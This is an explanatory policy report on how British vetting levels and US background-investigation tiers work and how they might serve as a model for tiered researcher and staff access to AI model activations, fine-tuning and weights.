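# Government security vetting levels as a model for tiered access to AI models

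## What security vetting is and what deep access to an AI model means

Security vetting checks whether an organisation can trust a person with a particular kind of access, both before granting it and for as long as it lasts. Governments have done this for decades, at levels ranging from quick checks for ordinary office posts to long interviews and financial reviews for the most sensitive ones. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models now face a similar choice about whom to trust, because some staff and outside researchers need to do more with a model than type questions into it.

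Ruth Hallam, an invented researcher at a British university, studies why language models give wrong answers. She might ask a developer to let her record a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it handles a question. She might ask to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on her own examples, or she might ask for a copy of its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. What should somebody check about her before the developer agrees, and should the check be deeper for the weights than for the activations?

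The question of who gets access is current in 2026 because developers hold stronger models than they release. The mid-2026 essay *Model access for third-parties* noted that in late June the public could not buy the strongest internal models at any price. Governments have also become interested in who may use such models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, covers a June executive order on early US government access and an export directive against foreign users. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that the US National Security Agency was considering security clearances for AI work on cryptography.

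### From a prompt to an answer

A language model is a very long calculation. When Hallam types a prompt, software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces every token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own fixed numbers, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token, so an answer of three hundred tokens takes about three hundred rounds.

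The fixed multipliers are called weights. The developer sets them by training the model to predict the next token in enormous quantities of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better. Once training stops, the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. The file that stores them holds the result of nearly all the computing time the developer paid for. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable machines, and change it, without the developer's help or knowledge.

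Activations are the intermediate results. Suppose a single unit in a layer receives the numbers 2 and 3 and has the weights 0.5 and 1. Its activation is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 4. If another prompt gives it 1 and 0, its activation is 0.5, because activations depend on the input while the model's weights stay the same. For a simple layer, h = f(Wx), where x is the list of incoming numbers, W is the table of weights, f is a fixed function (a common one turns negative results into zero) and h is the list of resulting activations. Hallam might collect activations from several thousand questions and look for a pattern that precedes wrong answers.

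Fine-tuning resumes training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes W. A developer can offer this through its own interface. Hallam uploads her examples, the developer's machines do the training, and she sends questions to the altered model without receiving the weights. With a copy of the weights, she could do the same on her own machines. The term "fine-tuning access" covers both arrangements, but the developer can read her examples and close her account only when the training runs through its interface.

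The three requests differ in access depth, meaning how much of a model a person can inspect, change or copy. An ordinary customer sends text to the model and reads its replies, which is enough for many purposes. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* considers fine-tuning and access to a model's internals much more important for people who study AI systems than for people who use AI to speed up their own work. Hallam studies AI systems, and her request is ordinary in her field.

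### Identity, background, clearance and need to know

People often use "vetting" to mean any of four steps. Each addresses a different question about Hallam, and passing one does not guarantee passing the others.

Ruth Hallam first has to prove her identity. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard, the minimum check on anyone who works in or for British government, requires the hiring organisation to verify her full name, date of birth and address from documents, and normally a photograph as well (UK government, 2024). The organisation must do this before it starts any application for national security vetting. This order makes sense because a clean criminal record is useless if it belongs to somebody else. But a genuine passport doesn't show that its holder is honest, and a university email address proves even less.

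The checker then looks at her background. At the lightest level, this covers about three years of employment history and any criminal convictions that still count in law. Deeper levels add credit records, the files of the Security Service (MI5), interviews and referees. Vetting depth means how far down this list the checker goes. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) describes the aim as "a level of assurance" about a person's trustworthiness, integrity and reliability, and says the checks give only a "snapshot". This is why *Vetting explained*, by UK Security Vetting, the body that carries out the checks, treats the first round as the start of a dialogue about risk that continues for as long as the person holds a clearance.

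Vetting has no pass mark. According to the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting*, an assessor weighs favourable and unfavourable information against the needs of the role, and also considers how open the person has been. The purpose is to protect national interests, not to judge anyone's private life. A brother in a hostile country or a debt would probably lead to more questions for Hallam, and might lead to a refusal for one post but not for another.

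A clearance is the formal decision, made after vetting, that Hallam may receive access up to a stated level. In Britain, UK Security Vetting gathers the information and the department that needs the clearance decides. Only government departments and agencies, the armed forces and police forces may make this decision, so neither Hallam's university nor an AI developer can issue a national security clearance, however thorough its own background checks. Passing the Baseline Standard does not amount to a clearance either.

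A security clearance does not by itself give access to classified files. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) describes a US clearance as a finding that a person is eligible for access; the person must still show a need for the particular material. *Executive Order 12968* (1995), in the Federal Register, sets three conditions for access to classified information: a favourable decision on eligibility after an investigation, a demonstrated need to know, and a signed nondisclosure agreement. Whoever holds the information must confirm the need before sharing it and challenge requests that seem poorly founded.

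Need to know means that a person gets only the access their work requires. Even if Hallam already has a clearance from an earlier defence contract, the developer should still ask what her experiment requires. If she wants to find the layer where a wrong answer forms, she needs one model's activations for a certain set of prompts. She has no obvious use for the weights unless the developer's interface cannot record those activations. She no longer needs access once the experiment ends. Under the executive order, employees likewise lose access to classified material when they no longer need it, and agencies may not request eligibility beyond actual requirements.

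The need-to-know principle exists because background checks sometimes fail. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Need-to-Know*, it limits the damage "that can be done by a trusted insider who goes bad". If the developer has misjudged Hallam, it loses some activations but keeps its model. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) balances need to know against a "need to share", because information is valuable to users only if they can access it. If the developer turns Hallam away entirely, it avoids any risk from her but learns nothing from her work.

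Organisations use the word "insider" differently. Here it means a person who misuses access that an organisation properly granted. NPSA, the National Protective Security Authority, which advises British organisations on personnel security, used a similar definition until May 2023. It now calls anyone who has or has had authorised access an insider, and uses "insider threat" only for insiders who intend to cause harm or are likely to. It changed the wording partly because people also cause harm by mistake. In writing about AI, "insider" often simply means an employee of a leading developer.

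### Why potential damage sets the depth of the check

Britain and the United States both base the depth of a vetting check on the damage a person could do in the post. According to the page for *Trusted Workforce 2.0*, the US programme to reform federal vetting, the degree of vetting depends on the risk and sensitivity of the position. *Designation of National Security Positions* (2015), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires agencies to grade each national security post by whether its holder could cause "significant or serious", "exceptionally grave" or "inestimable" damage to national security. British departments use a comparable scale, in which the required vetting increases as the expected harm from a leak rises from moderate to exceptionally grave.

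The agency therefore grades the post before it looks at any candidate. Executive Order 12968 rules out eligibility based on "any particular title, rank, position, or affiliation". At an AI developer, a junior engineer who maintains the servers holding the weights would likewise face a deeper check than a celebrated professor who reads activations from a small, old model. The length of Hallam's check would not depend on her prizes or how well known she is, but it might change if her request did.

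British ministers see highly classified papers without national security vetting, while the civil servants who handle the same papers for them go through intensive checks. The Institute for Government traces this exception to a long-standing principle that the state does not vet democratically elected politicians. The exception is based on the source of a minister's authority, not on how much harm the minister could do. It therefore offers little support for exempting an AI company's unelected founder or chief scientist from the checks that apply to everyone else.

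The rule's coverage of unclassified information is its more useful feature for AI. The American regulation's second-highest grade covers people with unlimited access to and control over unclassified information, including proprietary information, if its disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage. The UK government's *National security vetting* guidance likewise applies its higher checks to anyone who could "directly or indirectly bring about the same degree of damage" as a person with secret files. Model weights are usually a company's property and carry no classification marking, so a rule based only on markings would not cover them. These rules are only a precedent, though, because the American regulation covers posts in the executive branch, and although agencies can extend it to contractors, it does not bind a private developer that has no government contract.

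British departments consider potential damage alongside the threats they face and their own weaknesses, and their classification tiers reflect how much interest hostile actors are likely to show. The departments also require more vetting for regular, uncontrolled access to secret material than for supervised access. Two people who handle the same model weights could therefore warrant different checks if one works under observation and the other can take a copy home.

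AI has no agreed scale of damage. A British official who marks a document SECRET can refer to a published description of the harm that the marking implies. RUSI finds no comparable agreement on what counts as adequate access for those who test AI models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate access" without defining it, while developers set up their own tiers case by case. RUSI does not oppose tiers as such, but objects that outsiders often cannot see who sets them or on what criteria, and may have no way to contest the result. A developer that copied the government rule would still have to decide, largely alone, how much harm Hallam could do with a given set of activations.

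### Who might be vetted

Employees are the obvious group to vet, above all those who can access the model weights. Some come from abroad. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that risk-based checks let American developers keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want the federal government to treat the security of these companies as its own responsibility rather than leave it to private business judgement.

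Government vetting also covers people who are not on the government's payroll. Executive Order 12968 counts contractors, subcontractors, consultants and grantees as "employees", and under NPSA's *Role Based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance*, an insider in the broad sense could even be a business partner. The equivalent group around an AI developer includes the contractors who maintain its systems, the security researchers who look for flaws, and outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. It also includes government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and academics like Hallam.

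Academics fit the government pattern least well. British vetting depends on a sponsor, the organisation that asks for a person to be vetted and explains why the post needs it. The developer would plainly sponsor its own employees. Hallam's sponsor is less clear, because the university that employs her does not control the model, while the developer has no say over her career and sees little of her from day to day. One of them would have to state what access she needs and notice when she no longer needs it.

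The risk also depends on how many outsiders have access. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* suggests that a developer could grant outsiders access without much increase in its actual risk if they were far fewer than the employees with access, perhaps a fifth as many. This is a guess, and it assumes that an outsider is no more likely than an employee to misuse the same access. A developer that has never checked either group has little basis for that assumption.

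## The UK levels from BPSS to Developed Vetting

A British department sponsoring Ruth Hallam would have to name the level of vetting her post needs. The levels, from least to most thorough, are the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), the Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), the Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). UK government guidance, last updated in September 2024, lists the posts and checks for each level.

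### What each level adds

Everyone with any access to government assets needs BPSS, including temporary staff and contractors. The employer checks the person's identity, recent employment, right to work in the UK and unspent convictions (those that still count in law). According to the Cabinet Office, anyone who spent six months or more of the previous three years abroad must also account for that time. BPSS allows access to material marked OFFICIAL, the lowest of Britain's three classifications, and in exceptional cases to some SECRET material under supervision. The guidance gives no expiry date for BPSS.

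At CTC, UK Security Vetting (UKSV) takes over from the employer. The applicant fills in a security questionnaire. Unlike BPSS, the check covers spent convictions, which people no longer have to mention to most employers, and the files of the Security Service (MI5). UKSV may also look at the employer's records, including sick leave returns. An interview follows only if a concern remains or MI5 recommends one. Posts that need CTC include those close to public figures whom terrorists might attack, those that handle information useful to terrorists, and those that give unescorted access to certain sites. The Institute for Government explains that all parliamentary staff need CTC for this last reason. The department must review the clearance after ten years, or after five for contractors without a Facility Security Clearance, which is the government's approval for a company to hold classified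 material on its own premises.

SC is for people with long-term, frequent and uncontrolled access to SECRET material. It adds a check of credit and financial history with a credit reference agency, because a person in financial trouble may be easier to bribe. If the credit file raises questions that UKSV cannot settle, the applicant may have to complete a financial questionnaire and undergo a full review of their finances. Interviews are still rare. SC also lasts up to ten years, or seven for contractors without a Facility Security Clearance.

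DV shifts the process from searching records to questioning people. It covers frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET material and any access to TOP SECRET material under a codeword, which further restricts who may see it. UKSV reviews the applicant's assets, debts, income and spending, including any shared with a partner. A trained officer interviews the applicant, and officers also interview referees. The clearance lasts up to seven years. A renewal repeats the mandatory checks but may omit the referee interview.

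The interview usually lasts about three hours and mostly takes place by video, according to UKSV's guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2024). The officer asks about family and relationships, past drug use, money, general political views, foreign travel and hobbies, and looks for anything that would let somebody bribe or blackmail the applicant. Applicants may have to supply three months of bank and card statements, payslips and a mortgage statement. A credit file could show that Hallam owes £20,000, but an interview is more likely to reveal that she borrowed it for her brother and that his creditors have started calling her.

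SC and DV each have an enhanced form. The Enhanced Security Check (eSC) adds a detailed interview and a full financial review to SC, but no referee interviews. It applies to SECRET codeword material, to some overseas posts under a serious espionage threat, and to posts with a high level of access to certain information systems. Enhanced Developed Vetting (eDV) covers a very small number of posts, and a sponsor can request it only by prior agreement with UKSV and the Cabinet Office. It adds questions about family and travel, and an interview with the applicant's supervisor.

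| Check | BPSS | CTC / Level 1B | SC | eSC | DV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, right to work, employment history | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unspent convictions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spent convictions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security questionnaire | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security Service (MI5) records | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credit and financial history | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
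| Full review of personal finances | No | No | If concerns remain | Yes | Yes |
| Interview with the applicant | No | If concerns remain | Exceptionally | Yes | Yes |
| Interviews with referees | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Longest period before review | None given | 10 years | 10 years | None given | 7 years |

Depending on the level, the Cabinet Office also allows record checks on the applicant's partner, recent former partners, parents, partner's parents and anyone who shares the applicant's home. Applicants are asked in the questionnaire to declare any associates about whom they have security concerns, and told not to let those associates know. How useful these checks are depends on how long the applicant has lived in the UK, and departments look for three to ten years of residence, depending on the level.

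### Why CTC is not a junior secrecy clearance

Each level repeats the checks of the one below it, but the levels serve different purposes, so they are not strictly a single scale of trust. CTC protects people and places from terrorism. A cleaner at a sensitive site might need it without handling secret material, and the guidance gives CTC holders no more access to SECRET papers than BPSS gives. SC and DV correspond to the SECRET and TOP SECRET classifications.

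An AI developer that copied the British list unchanged, with CTC as the second of four grades of model access, would therefore get a check designed for a different threat. CTC would pick up an old conviction or a known link to a terrorist group, but it would not normally include a credit check, so it could miss an engineer whose debts made them more likely to accept an offer for the model weights. SC is the better starting point for guarding against theft of a valuable secret, even though CTC is a lower level and costs less.

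For AI, the more useful part of SC and DV is a clause, absent from CTC, covering people who could do equal damage without access to classified papers. For example, the UK government applies DV to people with frequent and uncontrolled access to Category I nuclear material, the most sensitive kind, where the danger comes from the material itself. It applies SC to anyone who knows enough to form a comprehensive picture of a SECRET plan, policy or project, even if they never hold the plan.

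Both cases have rough equivalents at an AI developer. Model weights resemble nuclear material because whoever removes them can use them. A senior researcher who understands the whole training method might take much of a model's value without copying any file. The eSC rule for information systems also fits the administrator who maintains the servers where the weights are stored, who may have no research role.

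These comparisons have limits because they require a department to judge that the possible damage is equal. Departments can judge this for nuclear material because they have long experience of what it can do, but they have no such experience with the activations of an unreleased model. The department responsible for a post also sets its vetting requirement, and most posts at a private AI developer have no responsible department.

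### How a department reaches a decision

Hallam could not apply for clearance on her own. A sponsor, often a human resources officer or a company's security controller, first confirms that the role needs clearance and that the BPSS check is complete. The sponsor then opens the application, and the applicant receives a link to the questionnaire. UKSV carries out the checks for that level and asks for more information if needed. It may cancel the application if the applicant does not reply.

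The vetting officer ends by filling in a summary form, and the government published a blank extract of it in *Publication regarding events surrounding the granting of Developed Vetting to Peter Mandelson* (2026). The officer writes a short assessment, then marks the overall concern as low, moderate or high. The form lists three possible outcomes: approve the clearance, approve it with risk management, or refuse or withdraw it. The second lets a department take on someone the officer has some concern about, provided that somebody manages the risk afterwards.

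The Cabinet Office gives four grounds for refusal. A person may have links to a threat such as espionage or terrorism, be open to pressure or improper influence, have been dishonest, or have otherwise shown that they are unreliable. Applying these grounds takes judgement. An offence counts for more if it is serious, recent or repeated. A trace in MI5's files does not rule out clearance, and MI5 advises the department on how much weight to give the information. Financial trouble can include excessive spending as well as unpaid bills. Failing to declare a conviction may itself raise serious concerns, and a department can withdraw a clearance later if it discovers a lie.

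The Cabinet Office's 2018 policy leaves the final decision to the department that needs the clearance, but this is now less clear, because UKSV's more recent guidance for applicants says that UKSV itself or a security unit serving several departments may decide. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Catherine Little, the permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office, said that she had only worked in departments that must accept UKSV's recommendation. She said that the Foreign Office and some others are "make recommendation" departments, which receive the same advice but need not follow it.

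UKSV recommended against granting DV to Peter Mandelson, whom the government had chosen as ambassador to Washington, but the Foreign Office granted it anyway. The prime minister learned this only in April 2026, more than a year later, and had not known that a department could overrule UKSV. Little told the Foreign Affairs Committee that she could not at first find any record of the reasons. An email that surfaced afterwards recorded the decision and some measures to reduce the risks, but did not say what the risks were. Sir Olly Robbins, who headed the Foreign Office, had told the committee that staff had described the case to him as borderline.

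The organisation that wanted the appointment also made the final decision on the risk, as an AI developer does when it vets a recruit it especially wants. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers, reports that the government suspended the Foreign Office's power to overrule UKSV and set up a review under Sir Adrian Fulford, a former judge. Under the *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026), he is to draw lessons about the vetting system as a whole. In *Government Departments: Vetting*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Jarvis (2026) promised a public summary of Fulford's findings. Seven weeks after the prime minister announced the review, Jarvis (2026) still said in *Public Appointments: Vetting* that the department concerned is accountable for appointments and the associated vetting risks.

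### Refusal and appeal

A department tells applicants that it has refused them clearance, but may withhold the reasons to protect national security or somebody else's confidence. Existing employees and contractors can appeal internally. The person who hears the appeal must have had no part in the original decision, and can see all the material behind it. If the appeal fails, the applicant has 28 days to notify the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, an independent body made up of a senior judge, who chairs it, and two other members.

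The panel can recommend that a department grant or restore a clearance, but it cannot order the department to, and it does not award compensation. In exceptional cases where a decision rests on secret information, the panel may offer the appellant a special advocate. *SVAP Tailored Review 2019* (2019), an official review of the panel, found that it was working very effectively. An applicant can also ask a court for judicial review. The judge may quash an unreasonable or badly made decision and send it back to the department, but cannot make a new one.

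Job applicants have no right of appeal to the panel. If a department refuses them before they take up the post, they may never learn why and can challenge the refusal only through the courts, or through an employment tribunal if it was discriminatory. Hallam probably could not appeal to the panel either, unless she worked for the department under contract. A scheme for outside AI researchers that copied the British rules unchanged would deny many academics the right of appeal it gave its own employees.

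### Aftercare between reviews

Full checks are seven or ten years apart, so in between departments rely on what they call aftercare, which consists mainly of reports from clearance holders and their managers. UKSV's guidance for existing clearance holders, also titled *United Kingdom Security Vetting* and last updated in February 2026, requires anyone with CTC or above to report a new partner, a divorce, a change of name or nationality, and any arrest, caution or conviction apart from minor traffic offences. SC and DV holders must also report a large change in their finances, such as an inheritance or a bankruptcy. DV holders must also report any change in who lives with them, including a lodger or an au pair.

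People with eSC, DV or eDV complete a security appraisal form every year, and their manager fills in part of it. If they ignore reminders, the department is expected to act and may suspend the clearance or let it lapse. Managers must also watch year-round for careless or worrying behaviour and report it to the local security unit. The system depends heavily on honesty and on managers who know their staff. Someone selling secrets is unlikely to report the change in their finances, but a manager might notice that they have begun to work alone at odd hours.

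The risk owner, the department that bears the risk if the person proves untrustworthy, can review a clearance early at any time. It can also set a shorter period from the start for groups it sees less often, such as military reservists and subcontractors. This rule would suit Hallam if she visited a developer twice a year and otherwise worked from her university. Nobody at the developer would see her often enough to notice a change in her, and an early review could partly make up for that.

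The clearance belongs to the sponsor, not the person. When a clearance holder changes employer, the new employer has to ask UKSV for a transfer, at the same level or a lower one. UKSV can also extract the SC element from a DV clearance that has expired or the holder no longer needs. The sponsor must tell UKSV when a person leaves or no longer needs clearance. If Hallam's university had sponsored her and she moved to another university, a new sponsor would have to state the need again.

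### How long vetting takes and what it costs

BPSS can take weeks or less, while DV can take more than six months, according to the Institute for Government. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) gives UKSV's targets as 25 days for CTC and SC and 95 days for DV. UKSV aims to meet the DV target in 85% of cases, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024). After UKSV finishes, the regulator allows itself up to 95 more days to make its own decision, so one of its applicants could wait 190 days without either body missing its target.

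Delays were much worse in November 2022, when DV renewals took 255 days against a target of 200, according to the National Audit Office. UKSV then began a programme to stabilise the service and completed it in April 2024. Jarvis (2025), in *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, told Parliament that UKSV was meeting all its targets for CTC, SC and DV. Jarvis (2026), in *Defence: Vetting*, repeated this in April 2026 but did not give the longest wait of the previous two years, which he had been asked for.

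When UKSV meets a target of 85%, about one applicant in seven still waits longer than 95 days, and the published figures do not show how much longer. UKSV also reviews its targets regularly with the departments that use it, so a target met in 2026 may not be the one in force in 2023. In one DV case with public dates, Starmer (2026) told Parliament in his statement on security vetting that UKSV vetted Mandelson between 23 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. Those 36 days included Christmas and the appointment was prominent, so the case is poor evidence of how long an ordinary applicant should expect to wait.

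Figures on the number of cases are older and less complete. The government considered more than 170,000 cases in 2017–18, according to an earlier investigation by the National Audit Office. Between April and November 2022, UKSV completed 49% more DV clearances than in the same months of the previous year, and 12% more at CTC and SC. Ministers no longer give a breakdown. When an MP asked in October 2025 how many cases were open at each level, Jarvis (2025), in *United Kingdom Security Vetting: Standards*, declined to say, citing the practice of earlier governments. Jarvis (2026), in *Cabinet Office: Vetting*, gave the same reason in response to another question about how many DV applicants had been approved or refused in 2025. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot calculate how often DV ends in refusal, or how often a department approves someone subject to risk management.

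Employers usually pay for vetting. The most recent official prices are for aviation. From April 2026, the charges are £115 for a CTC and £150 for an SC, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA Scheme of Charges* (2026). An Accreditation Check, a lighter check for people who work in secure areas of airports, costs £10.15. BPSS has no single price because each employer carries out its own checks, but the criminal record part costs £20, according to the Disclosure and Barring Service's *DBS reduces fees for checks and Update Service from 5 October 2026*.

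The best recent figure for DV is unofficial. *How much does security clearance cost in the UK?*, from the recruitment site Security Cleared Jobs, puts an initial application at £2,850 as of 2024. The site's figure of around £60 for CTC and SC is far below the aviation charges, so its DV price deserves some caution too. In a parliamentary answer, Keetch and Ingram (2003) recorded average costs for 2001–02 of £27 for a CTC, £34 for an SC and £1,101 for a first DV, excluding MI5's own costs. DV then cost about 32 times as much as SC, compared with about 19 times on the recent figures.

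Developed Vetting costs much more because interviews and a full financial review take hours of a trained officer's time. Searching one more database adds little to the price, as the small gap between CTC and SC shows. A developer copying the British levels could add credit checks for all its staff at modest expense, but it would have to decide much more carefully who needs the interviews. Even so, £2,850 spread over a seven-year clearance comes to about £407 a year for each person.

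### The unfinished move to numbered levels

The government has been trying to replace the old names and the systems behind them since 2019, when it launched a vetting reform programme. UKSV introduced Level 1B in October 2022 as part of that programme. The government now lists Level 1B together with CTC, with the same posts, checks and review periods. UKSV's guidance for applicants counts them as separate levels but does not explain how they differ.

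Progress beyond that has been slow. The National Audit Office reported that the first attempt to modernise UKSV's computer systems ran almost 50% over budget and that the Cabinet Office wrote off £2.5 million. UKSV was still using a system it had wanted to abandon in 2018, and did not expect to complete the reforms before 2024–25. According to techUK (2023), the technology industry's trade association, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee doubted the new plans were any more likely to succeed than the previous failed attempts. In February 2026 UKSV's guidance for clearance holders still used the names CTC, SC and DV, and its only numbered level was Level 1B.

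## The US investigation tiers and the positions they serve

The United States has separate names for clearances and the checks behind them, whereas in Britain "SC" can mean either. The US tiers, numbered 1 to 5, are kinds of background investigation, while Secret and Top Secret are clearances that a person may receive afterwards. The hiring agency grades the post, orders the investigation that the grade requires, and then judges the person on the results. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts 95% of federal investigations, around two million a year, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal auditor.

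### How an agency grades a post

Agencies call this grading position designation. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes the civil service's personnel rules, divides it into two assessments in its *Position Designation Tool*. The first covers public trust, meaning how much the holder's misconduct could harm the government's work and people's confidence in it, and gives a risk level of low, moderate or high. The second covers national security and gives a sensitivity level. A position is noncritical-sensitive if its holder could do significant or serious damage, critical-sensitive if the damage could be exceptionally grave, and special-sensitive if it could be inestimable, which OPM defines as too severe to compute or measure. All other positions are non-sensitive.

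A post's national security sensitivity sets a minimum for its risk level. Critical-sensitive and special-sensitive posts automatically count as high risk, and noncritical-sensitive posts count as at least moderate risk. But a post can be high risk without any national security role, for instance because its holder controls a very large budget.

OPM introduced the present system and its automated tool in November 2008. The official who uses the tool first considers national security, without assigning points. If the official judges the potential damage to be exceptionally grave or inestimable, the tool skips the public trust questions and prescribes Tier 5, according to NBIS's *Position Designation Tool (PDT) User Guide* (2020). For other posts, the official goes through a chart of duties, such as law enforcement, control of public money and protection of computer systems, and rates the damage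 that misconduct in each could do as severe, moderate or limited. Some duties meet an "automatic high-risk condition", which settles the risk level at once.

The October 2010 edition of the chart, *Position Designation of National Security and Public Trust Positions* (2010), gives the arithmetic. A duty scores 50 points for severe potential damage, 15 for moderate and 1 for limited. The official then adjusts the total for how far the harm could spread and how closely somebody supervises the work:

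P = 50s + 15m + l + a + b

Here s, m and l are the numbers of duties with each rating, a is the adjustment for spread, and b is the adjustment for supervision. A post with 50 points or more is high risk, one with 16 to 49 is moderate risk, and one with 15 or fewer is low risk. A single severe duty makes a post high risk unless the adjustments lower its score. Three moderate duties total 45 points, just below the high-risk threshold.

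Individual point values may have changed since 2010. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), refers agencies to a July 2022 revision. The tool still used points after that revision. OPM's training slides, *Position Designation Overview* (2023), list among users' common questions why the tool has numbers to add and subtract and why they keep getting the wrong designation.

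### One post worked through

Suppose a federal laboratory tests companies' unreleased AI models and has a post for a systems engineer who maintains the servers that store them. The engineer handles nothing classified. The official assessing the post decides, for now, that a leak would not damage national security, and so consults the public trust chart.

Two duties on the chart apply to the post, protecting government computer systems and protecting proprietary information. The official rates the first duty moderate because a senior colleague reviews the engineer's technical work. The official also rates the second moderate, expecting a leak to do moderate damage to the companies. Each rating adds 15 points, for a total of 30. The official then subtracts 10 because misconduct would affect only this agency's programme. The colleague's review is periodic, which makes no difference at this score.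 The final score is 20 points, which makes the post moderate risk.

If the colleague checked all of the engineer's work closely, the official would subtract another 10 points, and the post would be low risk. If instead nobody reviewed the work and a stolen model could do harm around the world, the computer duty would be severe. The total would be 50 + 15 = 65, and neither adjustment would lower it. The post would be high risk, although the job title and servers would be the same.

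The national security judgement then combines with the points. In today's tier numbers, the possible results for this one post are:

| Possible damage to national security | Close supervision, 10 points | Periodic review, 20 points | No supervision and worldwide harm, 65 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 4 |
| Significant or serious | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Tier 5 |
| Exceptionally grave or inestimable | Tier 5 | Tier 5 | Tier 5 |

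If an AI developer used this procedure, duties would be hard to rate because the official has only short descriptions to go by. Moving one duty from moderate to severe adds 35 points, more than any adjustment for supervision can take away. The chart puts managers at least at the same level as their staff, whether or not they do the work themselves, because they are responsible for the outcome. The head of the server team would therefore face the same check as the engineer.

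### Five investigations and three questionnaires

Each tier begins with one of three questionnaires, known by their Standard Form (SF) numbers. The Department of Defense's *Suitability Guide for Supervisors* (2021) lists the SF-85 for non-sensitive posts and the SF-85P for public trust posts. The SF-86 is for national security posts. DCSA (2025) set the prices below for agencies outside the Defense Department for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, though they still needed final approval at the time.

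| Tier | Form | Posts | Clearances it can support | Interview with the applicant | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SF-85 | Low risk, non-sensitive | None | Only if something prompts it | $197 |
| 2 | SF-85P | Moderate-risk public trust | None | Only if something prompts it | $455 |
| 3 | SF-86 | Noncritical-sensitive | Confidential, Secret, L | Only if something prompts it | $455 |
| 4 | SF-85P | High-risk public trust | None | Yes | $4,460 |
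| 5 | SF-86 | Critical-sensitive and special-sensitive | Top Secret, SCI, Q | Yes | $5,890 |

L and Q are the Department of Energy's clearances, mainly for nuclear information. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is intelligence material that only some holders of a Top Secret clearance may see.

The SF-85 covers five years of addresses and jobs, and the SF-86 covers ten. The SF-86 also has long sections on foreign relatives, contacts, business and travel, which is one reason a proposed vetting scheme for AI developers would use a private copy of it. An applicant who leaves something out may be refused for the omission alone.

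At the lower tiers, investigators mostly search records. They compare the applicant's fingerprints with criminal records and search federal files. A credit check is standard from Tier 2 upwards, but DCSA sells it as a $12 extra for Tier 1. A search of a state's own criminal records costs an extra $48 at Tiers 1 to 3. If the records or the form raise a question at these tiers, an investigator interviews the applicant, and the agency pays another $1,056. Checks abroad cost $990 at any tier.

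At Tiers 4 and 5, investigators interview every applicant, speak to people who know them and check records in the field. This work accounts for most of the $4,005 price increase from Tier 3 to Tier 4, and as with Developed Vetting in Britain, the money goes mainly on investigators' time. When an agency orders such work separately, DCSA charges $1,139 for a full interview with the applicant, $424 for speaking to each person who knows them and $275 for each record search. Interviewing the applicant, speaking to four people who know them and searching four sets of records would come to $3,935.

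Completing one of these investigations does not in itself give someone a clearance. ClearanceJobs' *Public Trust Position or Sensitive Position* (2023) quotes the federal standard, under which Tier 3 is the lowest investigation acceptable for access to classified information. An agency may also order a Tier 3 or Tier 5 investigation for a sensitive post that involves no classified material. One employee could therefore hold a Top Secret clearance while a colleague with an identical Tier 5 investigation and the same favourable decision holds none.

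### Two scales under one set of numbers

The tiers are numbered in one sequence but cover two kinds of post: public trust (Tiers 2 and 4) and national security (Tiers 3 and 5). A procurement official who commits more than $50 million a year may need a Tier 4 investigation without ever handling classified material, while a clerk who files Secret documents needs only Tier 3. The Tier 4 investigation costs nearly ten times as much.

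Tiers 2 and 3 cost the same, though only Tier 3 can lead to a clearance. *Public Trust Positions*, an article on a jobs website for people with clearances, notes that every post requiring a Secret clearance is also at least a moderate-risk public trust post, while the reverse is never true. Prices rise from Tier 1 to Tiers 2 and 3, then Tier 4, then Tier 5, but access to secrets follows a different order because Tiers 1, 2 and 4 cannot lead to a clearance.

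Public trust vetting may be the better model for access to AI models, because it covers harm to companies and individuals as well as to the nation. Under the 2010 chart, a position is automatically high-risk if it gives someone unlimited access to and control over proprietary information whose disclosure could gravely harm businesses or individuals nationwide or worldwide. A federal employee who controlled a company's model weights could well meet this condition. The agency would then order at least a Tier 4 investigation, which includes interviews, even if the employee didn't have or need a security clearance.

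Tier 4 is less suitable, however, if the main fear is that a foreign government will recruit an engineer to steal the weights. The SF-86's questions about foreign ties are then more useful than anything Tier 4's form, the SF-85P, adds on general conduct. An agency could get the SF-86 by designating the post critical-sensitive, which requires a Tier 5 investigation costing $1,430 more. To make that designation, it would have to conclude that the theft could do exceptionally grave damage to national security, not just ruin the company.

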